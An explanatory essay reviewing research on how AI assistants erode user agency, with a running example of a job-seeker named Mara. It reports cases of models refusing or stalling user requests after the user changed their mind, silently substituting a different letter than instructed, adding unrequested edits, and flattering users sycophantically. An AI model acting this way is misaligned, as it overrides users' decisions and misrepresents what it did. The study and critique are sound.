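Payment and feedback helped, but people still followed most of the assistant's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined the two measures, so we can't tell which mattered more. Feedback may have shown people that the assistant made mistakes, and payment may have made them think harder. With both measures in place, participants also solved many more puzzles without the assistant, which suggests that they were not just becoming more suspicious of AI. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and those who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability or said they enjoyed demanding thought were less likely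 to.

The figure of 79.8% overstates how much reasoning the assistant displaced, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the assistant would have done equally well without it, then in every 100 cases in which it gave them a wrong answer:

- about 54 people would have been wrong in any case;
- about 80 followed the wrong answer;
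- so the assistant accounts for roughly 26 of the 80.

This is only an estimate, since the people who chose to consult the assistant may have been worse at the puzzles than those who didn't. People who followed a wrong answer may also have examined it first, because the assistant explained its answers and even a careful reader could find a wrong explanation convincing.

Still, the assistant had a large effect. It turned about a quarter of these cases from right to wrong, even though people had what they needed to catch the error. Mara, too, could have caught the false salary by reading the employer's letter, but she adopted the assistant's summary instead. If her assistant had usually been accurate, she had a reason to believe it, and she surrendered only a single check that would have taken a minute.

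### The European Union's legal test

Lawmakers have had to decide which influences to prohibit without settling what philosophers mean by bypassing reason. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since 2 August 2025 companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

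For the ban to apply, a case must meet all of the following conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
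4. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The third and fourth conditions closely follow the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. The Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) draw on that directive to explain both conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

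According to the Act's introductory text, the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. This makes the law broader than Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, which covers only hidden influence and so excludes an open guilt trip. The law is narrower in another respect, because it requires significant harm and hidden influence can be harmless.

Mara's false salary meets the first condition, and it meets the fourth because she would have declined the job at 60,000. It also seems to meet the third in its effect, since she could hardly make an informed decision with the wrong figure. Whether it meets the second depends on where the figure came from. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, in a way that undermines their free choice. But not every false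 statement a chatbot makes by mistake counts, especially if the provider has told users about the chatbot's limitations. If the assistant misread the offer, the ban probably doesn't apply. If its maker had designed it to exaggerate salaries for employers who paid a fee, the second condition would be much easier to establish.

Significant harm would be harder to show. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe it is and whether it can be reversed. Mara is 20,000 a year worse off than she expected, but she earns slightly more than in her old job. Her main loss is her evenings, and she can resign when she discovers the mistake. A court might find the harm significant if she had also moved her family across the country or could not get her old job back.

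The shifted value is less likely to fall under the ban. The praise was not subliminal, since Mara read every word of it. It might count as purposefully manipulative if the company had designed the assistant to flatter people into staying with it. The guidelines also acknowledge that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and a regulator would need evidence that the assistant had done more than encourage her.

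The third condition is the hardest to meet, because Mara knew the salary and the hours when she accepted. One could argue that flattery made her less able to use this information, and the Act's introductory text mentions autonomy and free choice as well as decision-making. On a narrower reading, a person with all the relevant facts can make an informed decision, however she came by her values. To prove harm, a regulator would also have to argue that the job was bad for Mara even though it is the better choice by her present values.

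So the ban covers the false salary figure more easily than the change in Mara's values, even though there is a better case that something interfered with her reasoning when her values changed. With the false figure, she reasoned properly from wrong information. This difference makes sense for a law that authorities have to enforce. They can compare a salary summary with a contract. To show that an assistant had changed what Mara cared about, they would need a record of her earlier priorities and some way to separate the effect of the praise from everything else that happened to her in those weeks.

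## Does a delegated action carry out the person's decision?

A person can deliberate, decide what to do and still not do it. Without an assistant, this usually happens because she forgets, puts the task off or has second thoughts. If she asks an assistant to write a letter or place an order, it can also happen because the assistant does something other than what she decided and she doesn't notice.

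*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) separates two standards for judging this last stage. Task completion requires only that the action goes ahead, while faithful enactment requires that it carry out the decision the person instructed. Mara's swapped letter completed the task, since the employer received a reply, but it did not faithfully enact her decision.

We judge faithful enactment by comparing the action with an instruction, which is easier to observe than an intention. But an instruction can differ from the intention behind it. If Mara typed "accept" when she meant "decline", a letter that followed her instruction would contradict her decision.

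### Errors and unrequested edits

Some assistants depart from instructions by mistake. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on editing documents and then reversing each edit, for example by splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again. A perfect editor would return the original. After ten of these round trips, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The same models scored between 94% and 97% after one round trip, and few people would put a letter through the 20 edits that ten round trips involve. But the errors were often severe, and nothing marked them for the user.

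An AI model can change what a text means even when asked only to correct its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them. A model told to edit only the grammar turned this doubt into a condition, writing that America was not ready *until* it could introduce them efficiently. If an assistant corrected Mara's refusal in the same way, the employer might think she was negotiating.

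### Assistants that hold people to their past

Yang studied a different cause, in which an assistant's picture of a user, built up over earlier exchanges, overrides the user's current request without the user's permission. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in".

The evidence begins with 118 public reports from users. One user asked an assistant for a final image. The assistant listed the images the user had already requested that day, pointed out that several had also been "final", called the request procrastination and refused. In role-playing systems, some users decided that their character would leave, but the system wrote that the character stayed. People tend to post about strange or annoying experiences, so these reports can't show how common the problem is.

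Yang then tested six models. Each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In some conversations, the executive defended the decision or wavered over it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Each model received 45 requests. GPT-5.5 wrote all the messages, Gemini 3.1-Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 each, GLM-5 wrote 34, Kimi K2.6 wrote 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the resistance came from the conversation history. But the executive never explained the change of mind, and a model might resist less if a user explained theirs.

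Of the 197 messages the models delivered, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 supplied one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public. GPT-5.4 never wrote the email as requested, and in 13 of its 15 attempts it wrote one announcing a pause instead, although the closely related GPT-5.5 had delivered every message about Alex.

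### The substituted letter

Yang ran an experiment with 360 US adults to find out what people do with such a letter. They imagined they had invested $10,000 in a start-up, chose their strongest reasons for supporting it, and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then selected full withdrawal, signed a statement explaining the change, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter.

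Yang scripted the assistant's replies, so no live AI took part, and randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. In the compliant version, the assistant supplied the cancellation letter. In three others, it resisted first, either by citing the participant's top reason for investing (soft resistance), questioning the decision without mentioning that reason (neutral challenge), or openly opposing the decision (hard resistance). In the consent version, it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view before going ahead. In the last version, it supplied a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the difference.

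| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Final intention was to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Soft resistance | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Neutral challenge | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Hard resistance | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Consent | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Substituted letter | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

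When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 people sent a letter, and when it substituted a different letter, 52 of 60 did. The two assistants would therefore score about the same on a test of task completion. But 45 of those 52 people sent the suspension letter. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 gave suspension as their final intention, and 11 still gave cancellation.

Participants could see the change if they looked for it, because the whole letter appeared in the chat. They could not edit it, but they could send it, hold it or ask for changes. Anyone who asked for the letter to announce a withdrawal received a cancellation letter, but those who asked only for different wording received a reworded suspension letter. Few people seem to have felt that anything was wrong. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant tried to change their mind, participants rated the substituting assistant 2.37 and the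 compliant one 2.57, while the assistants that resisted or asked permission scored between 3.90 and 4.60.

It is less clear that the decision to cancel was the participants' own. All 360 chose full withdrawal, which suggests the story left them little alternative, and none had their own money in the start-up. Even with the compliant assistant, 26 of 60 people later said they intended to suspend. Only seven of the 60 sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent the cancellation they had requested and then said they wanted something else.

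This makes the 11 people less striking. They were 24% of those who sent the suspension letter, but at least 36% of those who sent a letter with the compliant assistant ended up with an intention that didn't match it. The fall in faithful enactment from 88.3% to 11.7% is much firmer evidence, because it is based on comparing each letter with the instruction the person had just given. Yang left out 125 people who took part while the recruitment platform was having problems, but including them gives almost the same result, with 11.2% of the substitution group sending a cancellation.

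### Why did 34 people end up agreeing with the letter?

Some of the 34 may have read the letter, seen that it kept the investment alive and decided that this was a better idea. If so, sending it carried out their new decision, and their reasoning was still linked to their action even though the assistant had disobeyed them. The low ratings count against this explanation, since someone who noticed that the assistant had replaced her decision would probably say it had tried to change her mind.

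Others may not have cared much which letter they sent, or may have had second thoughts unrelated to the assistant. Judging from the compliant group, about 26 of the 60 people who received the substituted letter would have ended up favouring suspension anyway, if the two groups were otherwise alike. In fact 42 did, including some who had not sent the suspension letter, so the substitution may account for about 16 of them.

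A third possibility is that people missed the change, sent the letter and adopted the decision in it as their own when Yang asked what they intended. Participants in the choice blindness experiments similarly defended faces and answers they had not chosen. If people did the same here, their final intention matched the letter only because they took it from the letter. The match would not show that their decision had been carried out, just as the uncle's accidental death does not show that his nephew's plan worked.

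Yang asked about final intentions only after people had sent their letters, so the results can't separate these explanations. Indifference and ordinary second thoughts could account for more than half of the people who ended up favouring suspension. For the rest, the low ratings fit later adoption better than persuasion. A future experiment could ask participants, just before sending, what they have decided and what the letter will do.

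### The right decision in someone else's voice

A letter can carry out a decision and still misrepresent the person who made it. Suppose Mara decides to turn down a job but hopes to hear about others from the same employer. The assistant writes a letter that correctly declines the job but sounds so final that the employer never contacts her again.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured changes of this kind with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the United Kingdom. In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the researchers asked the writer to edit it until it reflected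 her opinion. Readers rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

Readers' impressions changed on all 29 attributes the study measured. On scales from 0 to 100, writers with AI help seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6), but less angry (3.7). Their paragraphs seemed clearer (9.5) and much more informative (23.4). Readers also guessed that these writers were better educated and had higher incomes. The changes were smaller when the model started from the writer's full paragraph, but did not disappear.

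Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI assistance had made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI did not simply help people say what they meant, even though writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and, in just over half of those, said it reflected their opinion better.

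Writers welcomed some of the changes and objected to others. Asked how far they would accept each change on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated seeming clearer at 80.8 on average, but seeming more extreme at only 35.0. They also disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent emotions or social background. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor.

In a follow-up study, 669 writers did the same task, and most of them first had to acknowledge a warning. Some read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept these changes. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence makes their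 own paragraph sound extreme. Writers also know their own opinions, so they may find it hard to read the paragraph as a stranger would.

People who edit AI text to sound like themselves may not fully succeed. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports that such editing made the text more like the person's own writing, but it remained closer to the AI's. Readers can't easily correct for the AI's influence either, since they often can't detect it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers did little better than chance at spotting posts that AI had altered.

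Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by having the AI produce several drafts and choosing the one that best matched the stance they predicted for the writer's own text. This cut the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it made writers seem less clear and confident, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Developers who want people to like their product therefore have little reason to make this change.

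Most of these writers stated an opinion, as they intended. Seeming more extreme was an unintended result, as when someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. This is a smaller failure than sending a message that conveys the wrong decision, although in a job application or an apology, the writer may care mostly about the impression it makes.

### Open refusal and silent alteration

If an assistant refuses to write Mara's letter, her decision isn't carried out, but she knows it. She can insist, write the letter herself or use another assistant. If the assistant swaps her letter for a different one, she thinks she has finished and has no reason to try again. In Yang's experiment, participants whose assistant resisted only had to repeat the instruction to get the cancellation letter, and all of those who sent a letter sent the right one.

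In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with software errors. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. When the agent's code failed an automatic check, people readily recognised that it was faulty. When faulty code passed the check, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, although they knew that the check covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. The failed checks came with a comment explaining the problem, so the comparison partly shows the benefit of being told what is wrong.

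Open resistance still has a drawback, because many more people in Yang's experiment sent nothing when the assistant resisted. Even asking for permission to give advice had a similar effect. Some people may have reconsidered and decided not to cancel, in which case their reasoning still guided what they did. Others may have given up because they had to ask twice. Yang suggests that assistants should stop to check only when the stakes justify it.

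Refusal is usually the less serious interference with the link, because the person can still act on her decision in another way. But sometimes she has no other way. If Mara has to reply by midnight and can only do so through the assistant, its refusal blocks her decision as effectively as a swapped letter would.

### Interfaces that show the AI's choices

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) argues that an interface should help users notice the AI's choices and give them enough context to judge those choices. A summary does neither well, because a reader can't see what it leaves out.

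Their alternative keeps every word of a document but fades the less important ones to grey, so readers can still read a sentence that matters to them if the software fades it. In user studies, people answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with this display than with ordinary text. Earlier versions let readers hide the faded words altogether, which removed the main benefit because readers could no longer notice when the software had faded something important. These studies tested how well people understood a document, which is a different task from checking a letter against an instruction.

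Yang recommends that an assistant drafting a letter tell the user, outside the letter itself, about any important departure from the instruction and get explicit approval for it. A notice above Mara's draft might read, "You asked to decline. This letter accepts." Yang's experiment did not test such a notice. The notice would depend on software to detect the departure, and Glassman and colleagues warn that an AI can be confidently wrong about which of its choices a user needs to see.

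More information doesn't always lead to better checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, with and without these lists. The lists helped people find errors faster but barely changed overall accuracy (77% with them and 73% without). When people missed an error, they were more confident with the lists than without them (4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale). These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a list of completed requirements can falsely reassure people.

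Requiring people to give reasons has led them to accept fewer flawed AI suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented sources. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half of them had to write a reason each time. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as the others did (86% compared with 81%).

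Having students decide on each suggestion separately made little difference unless they also had to write reasons. Among students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion, 30.8% accepted all eight, compared with 32.3% of those who could accept everything with a single choice. Many of the written reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding", so part of the benefit of writing them may have come from slowing students down. If the result carries over to letters, asking Mara to type what her reply tells the employer might protect her better than showing her more about how the assistant wrote it.

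### When the person hands over the decision too

In the skipped decision, Mara never decides to decline, so the assistant has no such decision to carry out. Faithful enactment still applies to whatever she did decide. If she told the assistant to choose the option that best protected her evenings, an acceptance would violate her instruction as clearly as the swapped letter does. If she said only "You decide," either reply would be faithful, and the remaining question is whether she had good reason to trust the assistant with the choice.

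An earlier instruction can also conflict with a later one. In one of Yang's reports, a programmer told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn how to design it. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Like Ulysses's crew, the assistant was carrying out a decision the person had made in advance.

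Suppose Mara told her assistant in January not to let her accept a job that would take up her evenings, and in March she asks it to write a letter accepting one. The assistant can't carry out both decisions. She may reasonably want it to follow the January instruction if she gave it to guard against moments of weakness, but not if she has since reconsidered. If the assistant can't tell which is true, it can remind her of what she said in January and ask. But neither instruction allows it to write a letter declining the job and let her send it believing it is an acceptance.

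## Does the person's approval settle the matter?

A year after accepting the job, Mara loves it. She thinks the assistant helped her, and she would use it again for a similar decision. If she asked for the influence, liked it and is glad of the result, it may seem odd to insist that it reduced her agency.

How much a person's approval can show depends on when she gives it. She can give permission beforehand, as Ulysses did to his crew. She can express satisfaction with what the assistant is doing at the time, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. Or she can approve later, on informed reflection, when she knows how the influence worked and has had time to think about it.

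Permission can be part of the link between a person's reasoning and her actions, as when Mara deliberately adopts a policy of following the assistant's advice. But her permission covers only what she understood when she gave it, so she did not agree to weeks of flattery by asking for advice.

Approval that comes after an action cannot have caused it. Suppose a woman oversleeps, misses her flight and meets her future husband in the airport café. She is glad she missed the flight, but she never decided to miss it. Similarly, Mara could find out about the swapped letter and be delighted with the job, but she still would not have accepted it intentionally. She can decide to stay, and her own reasons can lead to that new decision even though they did not lead to her acceptance.

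Reflection matters more after the weeks of praise, because we then want to know whether her new priorities are her own. On Christman's test, they are her own if she would still accept them after learning how she came to have them. Approval she gives during a flattering conversation can't show that she would.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often people hand their judgment to an AI system in ordinary use. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

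They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. The false salary, the weeks of praise and the swapped letter are examples of these, in that order. The skipped decision would also count, because Mara's acceptance conflicted with her values. Deferring to the assistant would not be enough on its own.

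A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" was mild, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life was severe. For beliefs, the potential was severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information.

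To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Three covered the kinds of distortion, and four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as distress or emotional attachment to the assistant. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns, but an error of one level can mean a mild case is rated moderate. In a separate check, the filter wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

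The table shows the results, including some approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The figures come from one week of conversations with one assistant, whose models Anthropic has since replaced.

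In most of these conversations, users got what they asked for. When the assistant distorted beliefs, it usually agreed with what the user already suspected and rarely invented facts. When it took over actions, it most often wrote complete scripts. Some users came back 50 or 100 times in one conversation for the next message to send to a romantic interest, and the assistant supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait. Few users objected. Anthropic concludes that the problem comes from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it, rather than from Claude overriding them.

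The ratings therefore partly measure how much people delegate, and delegating is not always a fault. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a visit to the doctor has disempowerment potential in their sense, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that control.

### "It wasn't me"

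In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many soon regretted it. They made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The wording comes from AI-written summaries that give typical phrases instead of exact quotations, to protect users' privacy.)

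These remarks could describe different problems. Someone who says "it wasn't me" may mean that the message didn't express what she felt. Someone who wishes she had listened to her intuition had her own view but didn't act on it. Others may only have regretted the result, since many of the messages led to rejection or a worse argument. People also regret decisions that were entirely their own, so regret alone doesn't show that the link between reasoning and action was broken.

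About 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the total, showed signs of distorted action. That is about one in 50 of the roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Sharma and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone whose message ended a relationship might never come back to tell the assistant. If Mara came to regret taking the job, she would probably do so months later and tell her sister.

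It is less certain that 0.018% is a lower limit on how often the assistant distorted people's actions. Sharma and colleagues checked this part of the method against only a handful of clear examples, and even a low error rate can distort the count of something rare. If the model had wrongly found regret in just 1% of the 13,000 conversations, these errors would make up almost half of the 270. Sharma and colleagues reply that a model so prone to false alarms would have produced many while they were searching for examples.

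They also distinguish disempowerment from diminished agency. A person can act effectively on values that are not authentically hers, perhaps because someone manipulated her. In their framework, she has agency but is still disempowered. Their "authenticity" is close to what philosophers call autonomy, so their rates do not measure how often the link between reasoning and action broke. A user who confronts his colleagues because the assistant confirmed his belief that they were spying on him has been badly misled, but he acts intentionally and for his own reasons.

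### What a thumbs-up can show

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern held for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

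Such conversations also became more common in the rated sample over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about as models improved.

Approval fell well below average when there were signs that the user's actions had been distorted. This reversal is not very surprising, because those signs often included regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they thought the assistant had helped them see the truth. Mara, too, would have rated the summary with the false salary highly until she saw her first payslip.

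A thumbs-up is also vague. It applies to the whole conversation, so a user might be rewarding a kind tone or a quick reply. And nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

These ratings matter because companies can use them in training. Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would reward disempowering answers. They took 360 artificial conversations designed to provoke such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Then they selected the replies that the preference model scored highest, choosing from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

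The raters seemed to prefer disempowering conversations. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not, but it didn't protect users from them either. The test was rough, because the AI system that judged the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently when one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

### A misleading signal or a real wish to defer?

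Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations for these findings. Ratings may capture only short-term satisfaction, which would make them a misleading signal for training assistants. Or people may have a lasting desire to defer, which the ratings accurately reflect.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them, gives some support to the first explanation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions to create an objective version, two sycophantic versions and an ordinary one. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, the objective version received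 the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show people knowingly prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy in a separate test, and people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. Participants were also more likely to become less confident in their opinion after a discussion with the objective version (13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version), which can be unpleasant even when it is an improvement. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, so there may be a limit to how much flattery people enjoy.

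People can also approve of one effect of an assistant without approving of the others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. When participants could choose a response style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI became almost as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their social lives. Choosing an assistant in order to feel understood does not imply approval of that second effect.

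The daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed fit the second explanation better, because many knew the risks and accepted them. Travis, who used AI to help analyse data, feared that it was making him "dumb", and once had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Sal, the medical student who received a false investment figure, said that a chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable". Their approval doesn't seem to depend on not knowing what the technology does, but they could only weigh the effects they had noticed.

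Both explanations are probably true of some people. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, many writers preferred AI text that misrepresented them but disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people to rate an assistant's help at the time and again months later, after they had learned how it influenced them. Approval that comes from a lasting wish to defer should survive this, but approval that comes from enjoying agreement might not.

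If the wish survives, what the person wanted to hand over still matters. Someone who defers because she trusts the assistant to apply her priorities has not agreed to let it ignore them.

### Scoring assistants on support for agency

Researchers can test what assistants do instead of asking users whether they approve. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six behaviours they think support agency, with 500 questions per behaviour. One AI model wrote the questions, and another marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults.

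| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
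| Encourage learning | Help a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). For leaving important decisions to the user, averages ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic to 17.8% for xAI, the maker of Grok. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Newer models sometimes did worse. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

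Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people score 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI marker's agreement with the average human score was higher, at 0.58. The AI's marking was therefore reasonable by human standards, but people disagree considerably about these behaviours.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version of these criteria to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In conversations of up to six turns, with another AI model playing a persistent user, the models showed the desirable behaviours 72.7% of the time but avoided the undesirable ones only 45.8% of the time. The method differs too much from the original for these figures to show whether assistants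 have improved.

One of the ImpactBench conversations closely resembles Mara's skipped decision. The simulated user was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and an offer in another city, with better prospects but higher housing costs and less time with family. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested a way to compare them and asked what mattered most. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, the model admitted that it had sounded too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this answer as a failure because the model made the decision instead of continuing to help the user make it.

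### Is it paternalistic to protect someone's agency?

A real person in that conversation might have thought about the offer for weeks and just want a straight answer. An assistant that refused to give one to protect her agency would be overriding her wishes for her own good, which is paternalism. That seems especially awkward when the good is her ability to run her own life.

Researchers who measure these effects recognise the problem. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may reasonably prefer assistants with low scores, such as an experienced user who knows her question is vague and prefers a good guess to a clarifying question. They advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference a problem in itself, but they warn that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgments with its own can disempower her, even if the aim is to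 help her. Delegation is also often the best way for people to get what they want, as when the flat buyer hires a lawyer.

The most convincing reply draws on an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that if there were no time to warn him, someone could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide.

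An assistant almost always has time to give a warning. It could tell Mara that it would take the job for the prospects, assuming she doesn't mind losing most of her evenings. She would get the recommendation she asked for, along with the fact most likely to change her mind. If she replied that she had already thought about her evenings and still wanted a verdict, the assistant should give it. On this approach, an assistant can make a recommendation as long as it finds out, or at least mentions, what the recommendation depends on.

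A company has to train its assistant to respond in some way, and relying on instant ratings is not neutral, because it favours what users want in the moment over what they might want on reflection. The company could instead ask users in advance how hard the assistant should challenge them about major decisions. Mara might choose a setting on a day when she has nothing to decide, and she could change it whenever she liked, so the assistant would be challenging her because she had asked it to.

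Warnings have drawbacks too, since even a polite question made people in Yang's experiment less likely to send their letter. Warnings are best saved for decisions that are important or hard to reverse.

Going against someone's wishes is easier to justify when they are in no condition to weigh reasons. About one in 300 conversations in the Claude study showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis. Sharma and colleagues argue that in a crisis, the person's immediate safety should come before empowerment. Mara is only tired and undecided, so this argument doesn't justify her assistant in refusing her an answer.
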